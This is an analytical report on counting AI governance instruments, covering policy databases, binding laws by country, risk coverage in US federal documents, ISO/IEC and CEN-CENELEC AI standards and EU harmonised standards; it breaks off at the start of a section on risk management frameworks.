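Nearly all these figures are gross counts, which include instruments that are no longer in force. A net count would leave those out.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the US government and called for guidance on watermarking AI-generated content. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025 and issued another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which aims to reduce regulatory constraints.

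The Igarapé Institute names Biden's order as an example of an AI policy instrument and notes its repeal in an endnote. The order was still in force when AI-GED's coverage ended, at the end of 2024. An edition that ran to 2025 under the same rules would keep the old order under 2023 and add the new one under 2025. Deregulation would then raise the gross count from one to two and leave the net count at one, even though the safety-testing requirement would be gone.

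The same applies to the federal regulations. In 2025 the Executive Office of the President issued 28 regulatory actions on AI, more than any other part of government, while the administration was turning towards deregulation. Stanford HAI's examples of federal regulations include a Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

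A count of laws passed in 2024 includes some that were later postponed or blocked. Colorado's governor signed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, but legislators later postponed its main compliance dates to mid-2026. California passed several laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and a federal judge blocked one of them two weeks after the governor signed it.

Government programmes end too, often with less publicity than the repeal of a law. In August 2024 the UK's Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for technology and AI projects, including £500 million for a national computing resource. A compiler who recorded the announcement in 2023 would remove the entry only if they noticed the cancellation.

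AGORA's status labels roughly indicate how far gross and net counts might differ. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort AGORA's documents into hard and soft law, and found that 43% of the hard-law documents were enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. Many of the defunct documents are probably bills that never passed, so the 46% is not a repeal rate. But a count of every hard-law document in AGORA would be more than twice the number enacted.

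AI-GED's published variables include the year of publication but no end date, so a similar correction is not possible. Its total of 734 is therefore an upper limit on how many of the listed instruments were in force at the end of 2024.

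## Which types dominate and who issues them

Government programmes are the most common type of instrument in AI-GED, and governments issued about two thirds of its 734 entries. Only 24 entries are laws or binding agreements. These proportions depend a good deal on which sources are used and whether research funds are counted alongside laws.

### Types of instrument

The table sets the Igarapé Institute's 2025 figures beside those of its December 2023 edition, which had no separate types for laws and reports.

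| Type | December 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | 159 | 283 | 39% |
| Recommendation | 170 | 224 | 31% |
| National strategy | 72 | 108 | 15% |
| Voluntary commitment | 62 | 81 | 11% |
| Report | – | 14 | 2% |
| Law | – | 12 | 2% |
| Binding agreement | 10 | 12 | 2% |
| Total | 473 | 734 | 100% |

Recommendations were the largest type in the earlier edition, but programmes overtook them by making up 124 of the 261 additions. Most new entries were public policies of the kind the OECD's observatory lists, so the change in ranking is only weak evidence that governments have moved from giving advice to spending money.

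Programmes, national strategies and reports rarely require anything of developers. Excluding them leaves 329 instruments on how people should build or use AI: 224 recommendations (68%), 81 voluntary commitments (25%) and 24 laws and binding agreements (7%). The same calculation for the earlier edition leaves 242 instruments, of which 4% were binding.

This removes some things that matter for safety. For example, a government institute that tests advanced models fits the database's definition of a programme, so it would drop out along with research grants.

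The earlier edition also recorded whom each document addressed. About a third of the entries (162 of 473) addressed only the body that issued them, as when a ministry writes rules for its own use of AI. Another 222 had several audiences, and just 49 were for the private sector alone. The Igarapé Institute concluded that AI policies often express support for responsible practice but do little regulating.

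Of the 734 entries, 391 have the safety, security and robustness label, fewer than have the labels for human-centred values and fairness (450) or accountability and human oversight (412). The published tables don't break the labels down by type. If the safety label were as common among the 329 as in the whole database, about 175 of them would have it, including about 13 of the 24 laws and binding agreements.

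By contrast, the MIT AI Risk Initiative classed the overwhelming majority of AGORA's documents as hard law, mainly because AGORA contains many US federal bills and laws, while AI-GED has few bills of any kind.

Adding more laws to AI-GED would also raise its binding share. Stanford HAI counted 204 national laws from 2016 to 2024 that mention AI. Adding them to the 329 instruments would raise the binding share from 7% to about 43%, ignoring a few overlaps. Including the 180 US state laws from 2023 and 2024 as well would bring it above half. But many of these laws mention AI only in passing. Soft law clearly dominates among documents that are mainly about AI, but not necessarily among all documents with some provision on it.

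### Binding laws and treaties

The Igarapé Institute's list of active binding instruments, reviewed in January 2025, has four entries. Most of the other 20 instruments counted as binding were proposals. Counting only the four active ones would lower the binding share of the 329 to about 1%.

| Instrument | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Rules graded by how risky a use of AI is |
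| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | In effect since August 2023 | State control over generative AI, including a rule that its output must align with Chinese values |
| Peru's Law 31814 | In effect since July 2023 | Use of AI for economic and social development |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Adopted in 2024, with 37 signatories by November | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

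Even this short list overstates how much binding safety law existed at the time. The EU AI Act was in force, but companies had no duties under it in January because its first prohibitions applied only from 2 February 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Peru's law is mostly about growth, with less emphasis on safety. China's government issued its measures, so they don't clearly fit the institute's own definition of a law as something a legislature enacts.

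The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, calls its convention the first international treaty on AI. Nearly all of the signatories are European, but Israel and the United States also signed. Signing a treaty does not by itself bind a country to it. Treaties usually take effect only after enough signatories ratify them. The institute's list gives the number of signatures but not ratifications, so it does not show whether the convention was in force.

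According to the institute, the three laws apply to 23% of the world's population, and no binding AI law was in effect in Africa, South Asia, the Middle East or North America. For North America, this is true only of comprehensive laws, because Congress had already enacted many narrower AI provisions, mostly on national security, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. The number of AI laws US states passed each year had also grown, from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024.

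Some of the best-known measures never became law or were later revoked. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* analyses five early ones: the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order, Canada's AI and Data Act, China's interim measures and a Brazilian bill. By the end of January 2025, only the EU and Chinese measures were in force. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and neither the Canadian nor the Brazilian proposal had become law.

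Legislators have passed several more laws since then. Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*. When the Igarapé Institute published in June 2025, it left South Korea's law off its active list because the law was not due to take effect until 2026. The table lists the main additions.

| Instrument | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
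| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Enacted, with 2026 as its start date | General national law on AI |
| China's labelling rules | Final in March 2025, phased in from later that year | Labels on AI-generated content |
| US Take It Down Act | Enacted in May 2025 | Removal of intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes |
| Japan's AI law | Passed in 2025 | General national law on AI |
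| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Signed in June 2025, with 2026 as its start date | Bans on uses of AI that incite harm, discriminate or violate constitutional rights |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applicable from 2 August 2025 | Risk assessment, transparency and mitigation |
| Italy's AI law | Passed in September 2025 | National roles and rules to complement the EU AI Act |
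| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Disclosure of safety protocols and incidents by large developers |

### Movement towards binding law

The number of binding laws is rising. The Igarapé Institute expects binding policies to become more common as the technology matures and its risks become clearer, and the new national laws fit that forecast. Laws and binding agreements made up 2% of entries in the 2023 edition of its database and 3% in the 2025 edition.

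It is less clear whether binding law's share of all instruments is rising, because soft law is growing too. Stanford HAI reports that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national AI strategies in 2024, and such strategies are non-binding. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. AI-GED's figures stop at the end of 2024, and the law counts that run through 2025 exclude soft law, so there is no series for calculating the share in 2025.

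In US states, the number of AI bills introduced grew faster from 2024 to 2025 than the number enacted. States enacted about 16% of the bills introduced in 2024 and 12% of those introduced in 2025, based on MultiState's totals. The number of new laws still rose because the number of bills nearly doubled.

Some new laws are meant to limit regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, protects residents' right to own and use computing resources against undue government restriction. It is as binding as California's safety law, and each would add one to a count of state AI laws. Our World in Data warns that its count of national laws has the same problem, since one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

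The US federal government has also tried to restrict state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on such regulation from a spending bill, and in December the president issued an executive order aimed at limiting or overriding state AI laws. Most of the recorded growth in binding AI law has come from the states, so a successful federal challenge could reverse it.

The Igarapé Institute offers two explanations for the shortage of binding rules, but gives no direct evidence for either. Legislators may struggle to regulate a technology that changes quickly and that they do not fully understand, and private interests may have reduced the number of binding regulations. The time some laws take is consistent with the first explanation. Hung and colleagues found several US federal measures that took more than a year to pass, including one that took 664 days.

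### Issuers

Governments issued 496 of AI-GED's 734 entries. The table's last column estimates the shares without the roughly 345 entries from the OECD's observatory, assuming governments issued all of those.

| Issuer | December 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Share in 2025 | Share without OECD entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 295 | 496 | 68% | 39% |
| Companies and their alliances | 63 | 78 | 11% | 20% |
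| Intergovernmental bodies | 42 | 63 | 9% | 16% |
| Non-profit groups | 42 | 51 | 7% | 13% |
| Research institutions | 31 | 46 | 6% | 12% |

Governments issued 201 of the 261 documents added between the two editions, raising their share from 62% to 68%. The OECD's observatory excludes companies and non-profit groups, so a compiler who relies on it will keep adding government documents even if companies are publishing more than before.

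The 39% figure is also skewed, because many of the remaining documents come from inventories of ethics guidelines, the main source of company and non-profit documents. Including US state laws would raise governments' share again. Governments are the largest group of issuers on either calculation, but the size of their lead depends on which sources the compilers searched.

Companies have issued more entries than non-profit groups in both editions. The Igarapé Institute suggested in 2024 that companies write their own frameworks to reduce their risks and prepare for future regulation, but in 2025 it warned that companies may promote policies that suit their own agendas and that they know far more about their systems than regulators do.

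Almost all company documents come from the Global North, which the institute defines, based on UN classifications, as North America, Europe, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Companies issued 68 of the North's 516 entries (13%) but only five of the Global South's 183 (3%). Governments issued 63% of the entries in the North and 92% in the South. The institute says the higher government share in the South may be a sign that groups outside government have little say in AI policy in poorer countries.

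The OECD's exclusions explain only part of the difference. The observatory supplies 48% of the North's entries and 58% of the South's. If governments issued all of those, they also issued roughly 30% of the remaining entries in the North and 80% in the South. But the compilers also searched for each country's "AI policy", and these searches were particularly important for the South. They were more likely to find a ministry's strategy than a local company's code of ethics, so the real difference is probably smaller than it looks.

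### Countries and regions

Europe and North America together account for about 60% of AI-GED's entries. The shares below are percentages of all 734 entries. The Igarapé Institute gives slightly higher regional shares, such as 43% for Europe and Central Asia, apparently because it leaves out entries that cover several regions.

| Region | To 2019 | 2020–2024 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
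| Europe and Central Asia | 139 | 160 | 299 | 41% |
| North America | 66 | 81 | 147 | 20% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 54 | 75 | 129 | 18% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 14 | 31 | 45 | 6% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 11 | 24 | 35 | 5% |
| South Asia | 7 | 19 | 26 | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | 12 | 15 | 2% |
| Several countries | 25 | 13 | 38 | 5% |

The United States has the most entries, with 131, and the United Kingdom is second with 50. Germany has 33, France 28, China 27, Australia 26, India 25 and Singapore 24.

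The four regions with the fewest entries are catching up. Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa had 11% of the entries up to 2019 and 21% of those from 2020 to 2024. The numbers are still small in sub-Saharan Africa, where the 300% growth that the institute reports is a rise from three documents to 12 across more than 40 countries.

By the institute's count, the Global South's share of new instruments rose from 20% in 2017 (about ten entries) to 38% in 2024 (somewhat under 30). Part of the rise comes from a drop in new European entries, from 52 in 2022 to 22 in 2024. If Europe had matched its 2022 figure, the Global South's share in 2024 would have been about 27%.

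The "Global South" category also includes some rich countries. The institute describes the group as lower- and middle-income countries, but the definition it uses includes Singapore and the Gulf states. China, India and Singapore account for 76 of the group's 183 entries.

The institute's table of entries by income level probably swaps the labels for low-income and upper-middle-income countries. It lists 105 entries for low-income countries, but sub-Saharan Africa, where most of those countries are, has 15 in total. If the labels were corrected, low-income countries would have three entries, all from Rwanda.

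Those three are at the low end of a database in which 545 entries, or 74%, come from high-income countries. The institute compared the number of entries per country with several national indicators and found the closest relationship with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. The 15 best-prepared countries have 46% of the entries according to one page of the institute's publication and 53% according to another. The relationship is partly circular, because the quality of a country's legal framework is one of the index's four components. Internet access was a poor predictor. Iceland and Qatar have few instruments although everyone there is online, while India has 25 with less than half its population online.

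More poor countries are now writing national AI strategies. Stanford HAI reports new strategies in countries including Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Costa Rica and Jamaica, while high-income countries are adding them more slowly. Its data cover only whether a government has published a strategy, which indicates what the government intends to do.

International agreements leave out even more countries. According to the UN's *Technology and Innovation Report* of 2025, as cited by the Igarapé Institute, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have neither proposed nor joined any international AI policy instrument. That is about 60% of the UN's 193 members. The figure must exclude UN initiatives, because the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 includes commitments on AI governance and is open to every member. Most of the countries that help set the international frameworks belong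 to the G7, a group of large, rich democracies.

Countries that issue many instruments at home are not necessarily more willing to sign international ones. The United States and the United Kingdom have the most entries in AI-GED, but both refused to sign the declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries signed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

### Risks the documents cover

The best evidence on which risks the documents address comes from AGORA, mostly from its US federal documents. The table gives Hung and colleagues' figures for 14 of the 24 risks in MIT's classification. A document counts as detailed if it sets out specific measures against the risk.

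| Risk | Documents that mention it (of 684) | Detailed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Competitive races to develop AI | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
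| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The table omits governance failure, a category that the MIT AI Risk Initiative considers unreliable.

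Among the remaining risks, security appears in the most documents, nearly nine times as many as AI that pursues its own goals. A narrow definition of "safety" that covers only unintended harm would exclude the risk that US federal documents mention most often.

The ranking changes when brief mentions are excluded. Transparency rises from fifth place to second, almost level with security and robustness. Competitive races fall from third to eighth because five out of six documents that mention them do so briefly. Part of the reason may be that a requirement to explain an automated decision is fairly easy to write, while a single government can do little about a race between countries.

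The pattern is similar in the whole archive of about 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security, robustness, privacy and transparency among the most covered risks, and AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm as the least covered. The federal documents make up about two thirds of the archive, so this adds little independent confirmation.

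Several explanations are plausible. Legislators can adapt existing laws and technical methods for privacy and security, while risks from interacting AI agents are new and hard to specify. Hung and colleagues add that risks such as inequality and concentrated power involve disputes over who should gain and lose, which makes agreement harder. They also raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without making enforceable rules to address it, but caution that a document's length and level of detail cannot prove this.

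The documents also concentrate on the government's own activities. National security appears in 415 of the 684 federal documents and public administration in 392, compared with 170 for health care and 93 for finance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that developers and the organisations that deploy AI receive nearly equal attention in the wider archive, which it says reflects how governments think responsibility should be divided.

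Hung and colleagues compared this coverage with a survey in which 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on each risk that also mention the sector. For example, finance has a rating of 5 for fraud, which becomes 1, and 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is 0.8. Finance has the widest average gap of any sector across all 24 risks, with extra weight given to large gaps.

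The size of that gap means little by itself, because it could fall to zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, and few documents cover that many sectors. The ranking is more useful, but AGORA excludes general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Finance is among the most heavily regulated sectors, so a bank's AI system may be subject to many rules that these figures leave out.

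*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers fewer documents but looks beyond US federal ones and considers whether the provisions on each risk can be enforced. It scores 21 instruments on 29 risks, for a total of 609 pairs. A score of 0 means that the instrument ignores the risk, 1 that it mentions it, 2 that it has some provisions against it, and 3 that it also has a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, which implies that at least about 40% of the pairs scored 0. Only 2%, or about 12 pairs, scored 3, almost all of them in the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

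One person chose the instruments and assigned the scores, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the post's results match MIT's in that economic and social risks receive the least attention. In the post's scoring, companies' own voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models.

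## How technical standards for AI are made and how many exist

AI-GED has no separate category for technical standards, so the best way to count them is from the records of the bodies that write them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee, SC 42, which first met in April 2018. By June 2026 it had 43 current publications on AI and data, none with a title that mentions alignment or dangerous capabilities.

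### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the American National Standards Institute. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 were full members and 26 were observers in September 2025.

A new standard goes through six stages. The Bureau of Indian Standards describes how drafting works, and ISO (2026) gives the rules for the last two votes.

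1. A member proposes the standard, and work starts if a majority of members agree.
2. Experts in a working group write a working draft.
3. The committee circulates a committee draft to every member country for comment.
4. National bodies vote on a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of those that cast a vote.
5. They vote again on a final draft, with the same threshold.
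6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

From the third stage on, each country forms its position in a "national mirror committee" of its own experts. Abstentions don't count, so if 40 bodies vote and nine abstain, 30 approvals are enough.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, is an example of how long a standard takes to make. The dates below come from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee; AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an entry in a British catalogue of AI standards; and the final draft that ISO/IEC (2023) circulated.

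| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42 sets up an advisory group on a management standard for AI |
| April 2020 | SC 42 approves a study of whether the standard is justified |
| 26 August 2020 | Pre-draft stage |
| October 2020 | SC 42 approves the project plan |
| 9 November 2022 | Draft stage |
| 22 September 2023 | Date on the final draft |
| 18 December 2023 | Publication |

Getting from the pre-draft stage to publication took almost 40 months, or 50 months counting from the advisory group. About two thirds of the 40 months had passed before the draft stage began.

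Other standards took about as long. SC 42 approved plans for eight standards at its October 2020 meeting, including ISO/IEC 42001. Seven of them were published in the year to September 2024, three to four years after approval, according to the committee's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). The eighth, a quality model for AI systems, came out the year before.

Even amendments can take three years. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a 36-month timetable for an amendment that adds generative AI to its terminology standard. The timetable ends on 26 October 2026, nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT.

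### What certification to ISO/IEC 42001 attests

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply it, according to the scope text in iTeh Standards' sales catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. An organisation can follow the standard on its own or pay an independent body to audit and certify its AI management system.

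A certificate means that the auditor found that the management system met the standard's requirements, not that any particular AI model is safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company whose chatbot gave wrong medical advice in 5% of conversations could still pass if it had assessed that risk, made someone responsible for it and followed its procedures for correcting errors.

Auditors have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies. SC 42 published it in the year to September 2025, at least nine months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the first auditors to issue certificates had only the general rules to follow.

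Several related standards cover parts of the same work.

| Document | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Terms and concepts | Standard |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Managing risks from AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing how an AI system affects people and society | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements |
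| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Keeping automated AI systems controllable | Technical specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functions that keep equipment safe | Technical report |

ISO/IEC 23894 is the standard closest to a risk management framework. It describes how organisations can include AI risks in their existing risk management, and they can adapt it to their circumstances. It is guidance, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. Technical reports are weaker still, since they survey a subject without setting requirements. At least 13 of SC 42's 43 current publications are technical reports.

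### SC 42's output since 2020

The table combines ISO's web page from December 2020, three of the committee's business plans, and ISO's list of titles from June 2026. The totals for 2021 and 2023 are each calculated from the following year's plan.

| Date | Published | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 6 | 22 |
| September 2021 | 7 | – |
| September 2022 | 14 | 29 |
| September 2023 | 20 | – |
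| September 2024 | 32 | 44 |
| September 2025 | 40 | 61 |
| June 2026 | 43 | 49 |

The number of published documents grew sevenfold in five and a half years, but from a base of only six in December 2020, most of which had little to do with AI. Judging by the order of iTeh's catalogue, five were about big data, a subject SC 42 took over from an earlier group in 2018, and the sixth was an overview of trustworthiness in AI.

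The committee's output peaked at 12 documents in the year to September 2024 and fell to eight the following year. The totals up to 2025 appear to include every edition, while the June 2026 total of 43 leaves out one withdrawn edition of a collection of use cases. Including that edition brings the total to 44, so the committee published only four documents in the nine months after September 2025.

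The figure of 61 projects in progress is probably too high. The committee had 44 in September 2024 and added 17 over the next year, which makes 61, but it also published eight. Subtracting those leaves 53, much closer to the 49 on ISO's list nine months later. Of those 49, 23 had not reached the committee draft stage. If they take as long as ISO/IEC 42001 did, most of them are probably years from publication.

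According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022), the committee already saw its scale as a problem when it had 29 active projects, because it had to train new editors and maintain quality while more proposals arrived.

### Why the totals differ

In Europe, the general standards body CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Portail Qualité, a website of the Luxembourg government, lists 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The list includes EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

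Adding JTC 21's 18 standards to SC 42's 43 would count some texts twice, because many of JTC 21's standards are adoptions of international ones, according to Ireland's standards body, NSAI. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is also a European standard and, in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026), a Slovenian one. Britain and Australia have adopted it too, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) and Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. A catalogue that includes national standards could have five entries for this one text, or many more if it covered every country that has adopted it. The Genorma catalogue lists the European versions of several AI standards twice.

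Counting drafts makes a bigger difference to the total. The AI Standards Hub tracks standards from the pre-draft stage, so its total depends on whether the user filters out unfinished ones. Including drafts would raise SC 42's total from 43 to 92, although some of the drafts are amendments or new editions of documents already on the list.

People who count AI standards also disagree about what qualifies. Leaving out SC 42's six documents on big data would lower its total to 37. A keyword search can raise a total instead. Genorma's results include the "Artificial Intelligence Exchange and Service Tie to All Test Environments", which, judging by its title, is about linking test systems.

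Published totals vary even for SC 42 alone. iTeh counts 45 published standards, while ISO's page for the committee gives a figure of 59 for standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. That is more than SC 42 has ever published, so the figure must include something else, perhaps drafts.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched an AI Standards Exchange Database in Geneva in 2025. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the database includes standards from the ITU, ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force. Other international and regional bodies were still considering whether to join. A count from the database at launch would therefore cover more issuers than SC 42's list but leave out standards that JTC 21 wrote itself.

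### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In outline, the process works like this:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard.
2. The bodies draft, approve and publish it.
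3. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company can comply another way, but it then has to show that its method is good enough.

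The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026 as the first harmonised standard for the Act. The announcement was slightly early, because the presumption of conformity depends on the reference in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and takes effect on 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision.

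It isn't obvious that the presumption of conformity extends to quality management, because the European Commission's request for standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and quality management comes under Article 17. But Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several of SC 42's standards, writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard is meant to give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission's decision to cite EN 18286 suggests that it agrees.

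The other standards for high-risk systems are later. According to iTeh Standards' records, the drafts *prEN 18286*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* all missed their due dates for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote.

| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
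| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness, including logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |

The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also reached its enquiry only in May 2026.

The short original timetable is part of the explanation. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before the Act was final, and later revised it to match the finished law. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. If a standard requested in 2023 took 40 months, as ISO/IEC 42001 did, it would appear between May 2026 and April 2027, and the Commission would still have to review it.

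In October 2025, the standards bodies tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a measure that lets a draft skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. EN 18286 apparently did not skip it, because iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The standard still came out about six months before the date first listed.

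The EU then postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

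The voluntary standards were not ready in time, which was one official reason for postponing the binding law by a year or more. The second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late standards and to countries' delays in setting up their systems of oversight.

The new dates leave companies a little time to apply the standards. The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect about three months after the standard's adoption. If prEN 18229-1 appears in May 2027 and its citation takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first duties start.

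### Standards for advanced AI

Most of SC 42's work is on data, terminology and management. The table sorts its 43 current publications by title, and a few could fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Data and big data | 13 |
| Terms, overviews, use cases and computing | 10 |
| Trustworthiness, including bias, robustness, explainability and control | 10 |
| Management, governance and audit | 6 |
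| Quality measurement and testing | 4 |

None of the 43, or of the 49 documents under development, mentions alignment or dangerous capabilities in its title. This is only rough evidence, because a general standard can cover a risk without naming it. For example, a company could use ISO/IEC 23894 to manage the risk that its model helps someone build a weapon, but the standard does not specify which abilities to test for or how much risk is too much.

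ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability, is probably the published document that comes closest to addressing loss of control of an AI system. It covers how to observe the state of an automated system, transfer control of it and verify that this works. Its scope text does not mention systems that might resist a transfer of control.

Several drafts come closer to the methods used on advanced models:

- guidance on the risks of generative AI, at the committee draft stage in June 2026
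- a standard on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, at the working draft stage
- guidance on human oversight, at the final draft stage
- a list of the data to include in reports of AI incidents, at the working draft stage

Another draft, with "capabilities" in its title, began as a taxonomy of what AI systems can do and the methods they use, so it is unlikely to set limits on dangerous capabilities.

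SC 42's 2025 business plan includes work on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The data group planned to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and another group expected to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. The working group on computing listed a "potential AGI related topic" under work for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.

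The EU's harmonised standards don't fill the gap because they cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not the most advanced general-purpose models. There may also be a scientific obstacle, since a requirement is useful only if an auditor can check it, and nobody can yet check a model's goals. That explains the lack of alignment standards better than it explains the lack of standards on dangerous capabilities, which developers already test for.

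### Speed and access

Critics say standards bodies are slow and hard for civil society to join. The dates above support the first complaint. A standard can take three to four years, and a method that was current when work began may be out of date by publication.

Some evidence supports the second complaint too. Only national bodies vote in SC 42, though outside organisations can comment as "liaisons". SC 42 had eight liaison organisations in December 2020 and now has 29. Two of the original eight, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, represent consumers or workers. Of the 21 additions, only the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is clearly a civil liberties group, and it can participate only in working groups. Most of the others are industry associations, intergovernmental organisations or other standards bodies.

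A small charity may also lack the staff time to follow a standard's development for four years, and the published standard usually costs money to read. ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001. In 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard free, but that is one of 43 documents.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission how it reviews the drafting of AI standards, how transparent the process is and who can take part. The Commission replied that recognised standards bodies develop the standards at its request and that it assesses the results before citing them. That assessment takes place after the text is finished, so it does not replace participation in the drafting.

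Speed and access can also conflict. Under the October 2025 shortcut, a draft that gets a positive enquiry is published, and the drafters deal with comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and note that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. But if a consumer group found a serious flaw at that stage, the standard could still be published with it.

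The main argument for the slow process is that one agreed standard can replace many national ones. A company that sells AI in Britain, Australia and Slovenia can use the same text of ISO/IEC 42001 in all three. Fewer votes or a lower approval threshold would speed up the process, but outvoted countries might then write their own versions.

International standards work well for terminology and management, which change slowly and which every country needs. They work less well where regulators want something more specific. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for the AI Act although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, and only standards cited in the Official Journal carry the presumption of conformity. A company certified to the international standard may therefore also have to work through the European one before it can sell a high-risk system in the EU.

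## Risk management frameworks from governments and companies

A government agency or a company can publish a risk management framework as soon as its own staff agree on one, while a standards body can take three or four years to publish a standard. The best-known government framework is the one the US agency NIST published in January 2023. The AI company Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework that September. Twelve developers now have one, a number unchanged since February 2025, but they have revised the texts a great deal, and not always to make their promises stricter.

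### The common cycle in government frameworks

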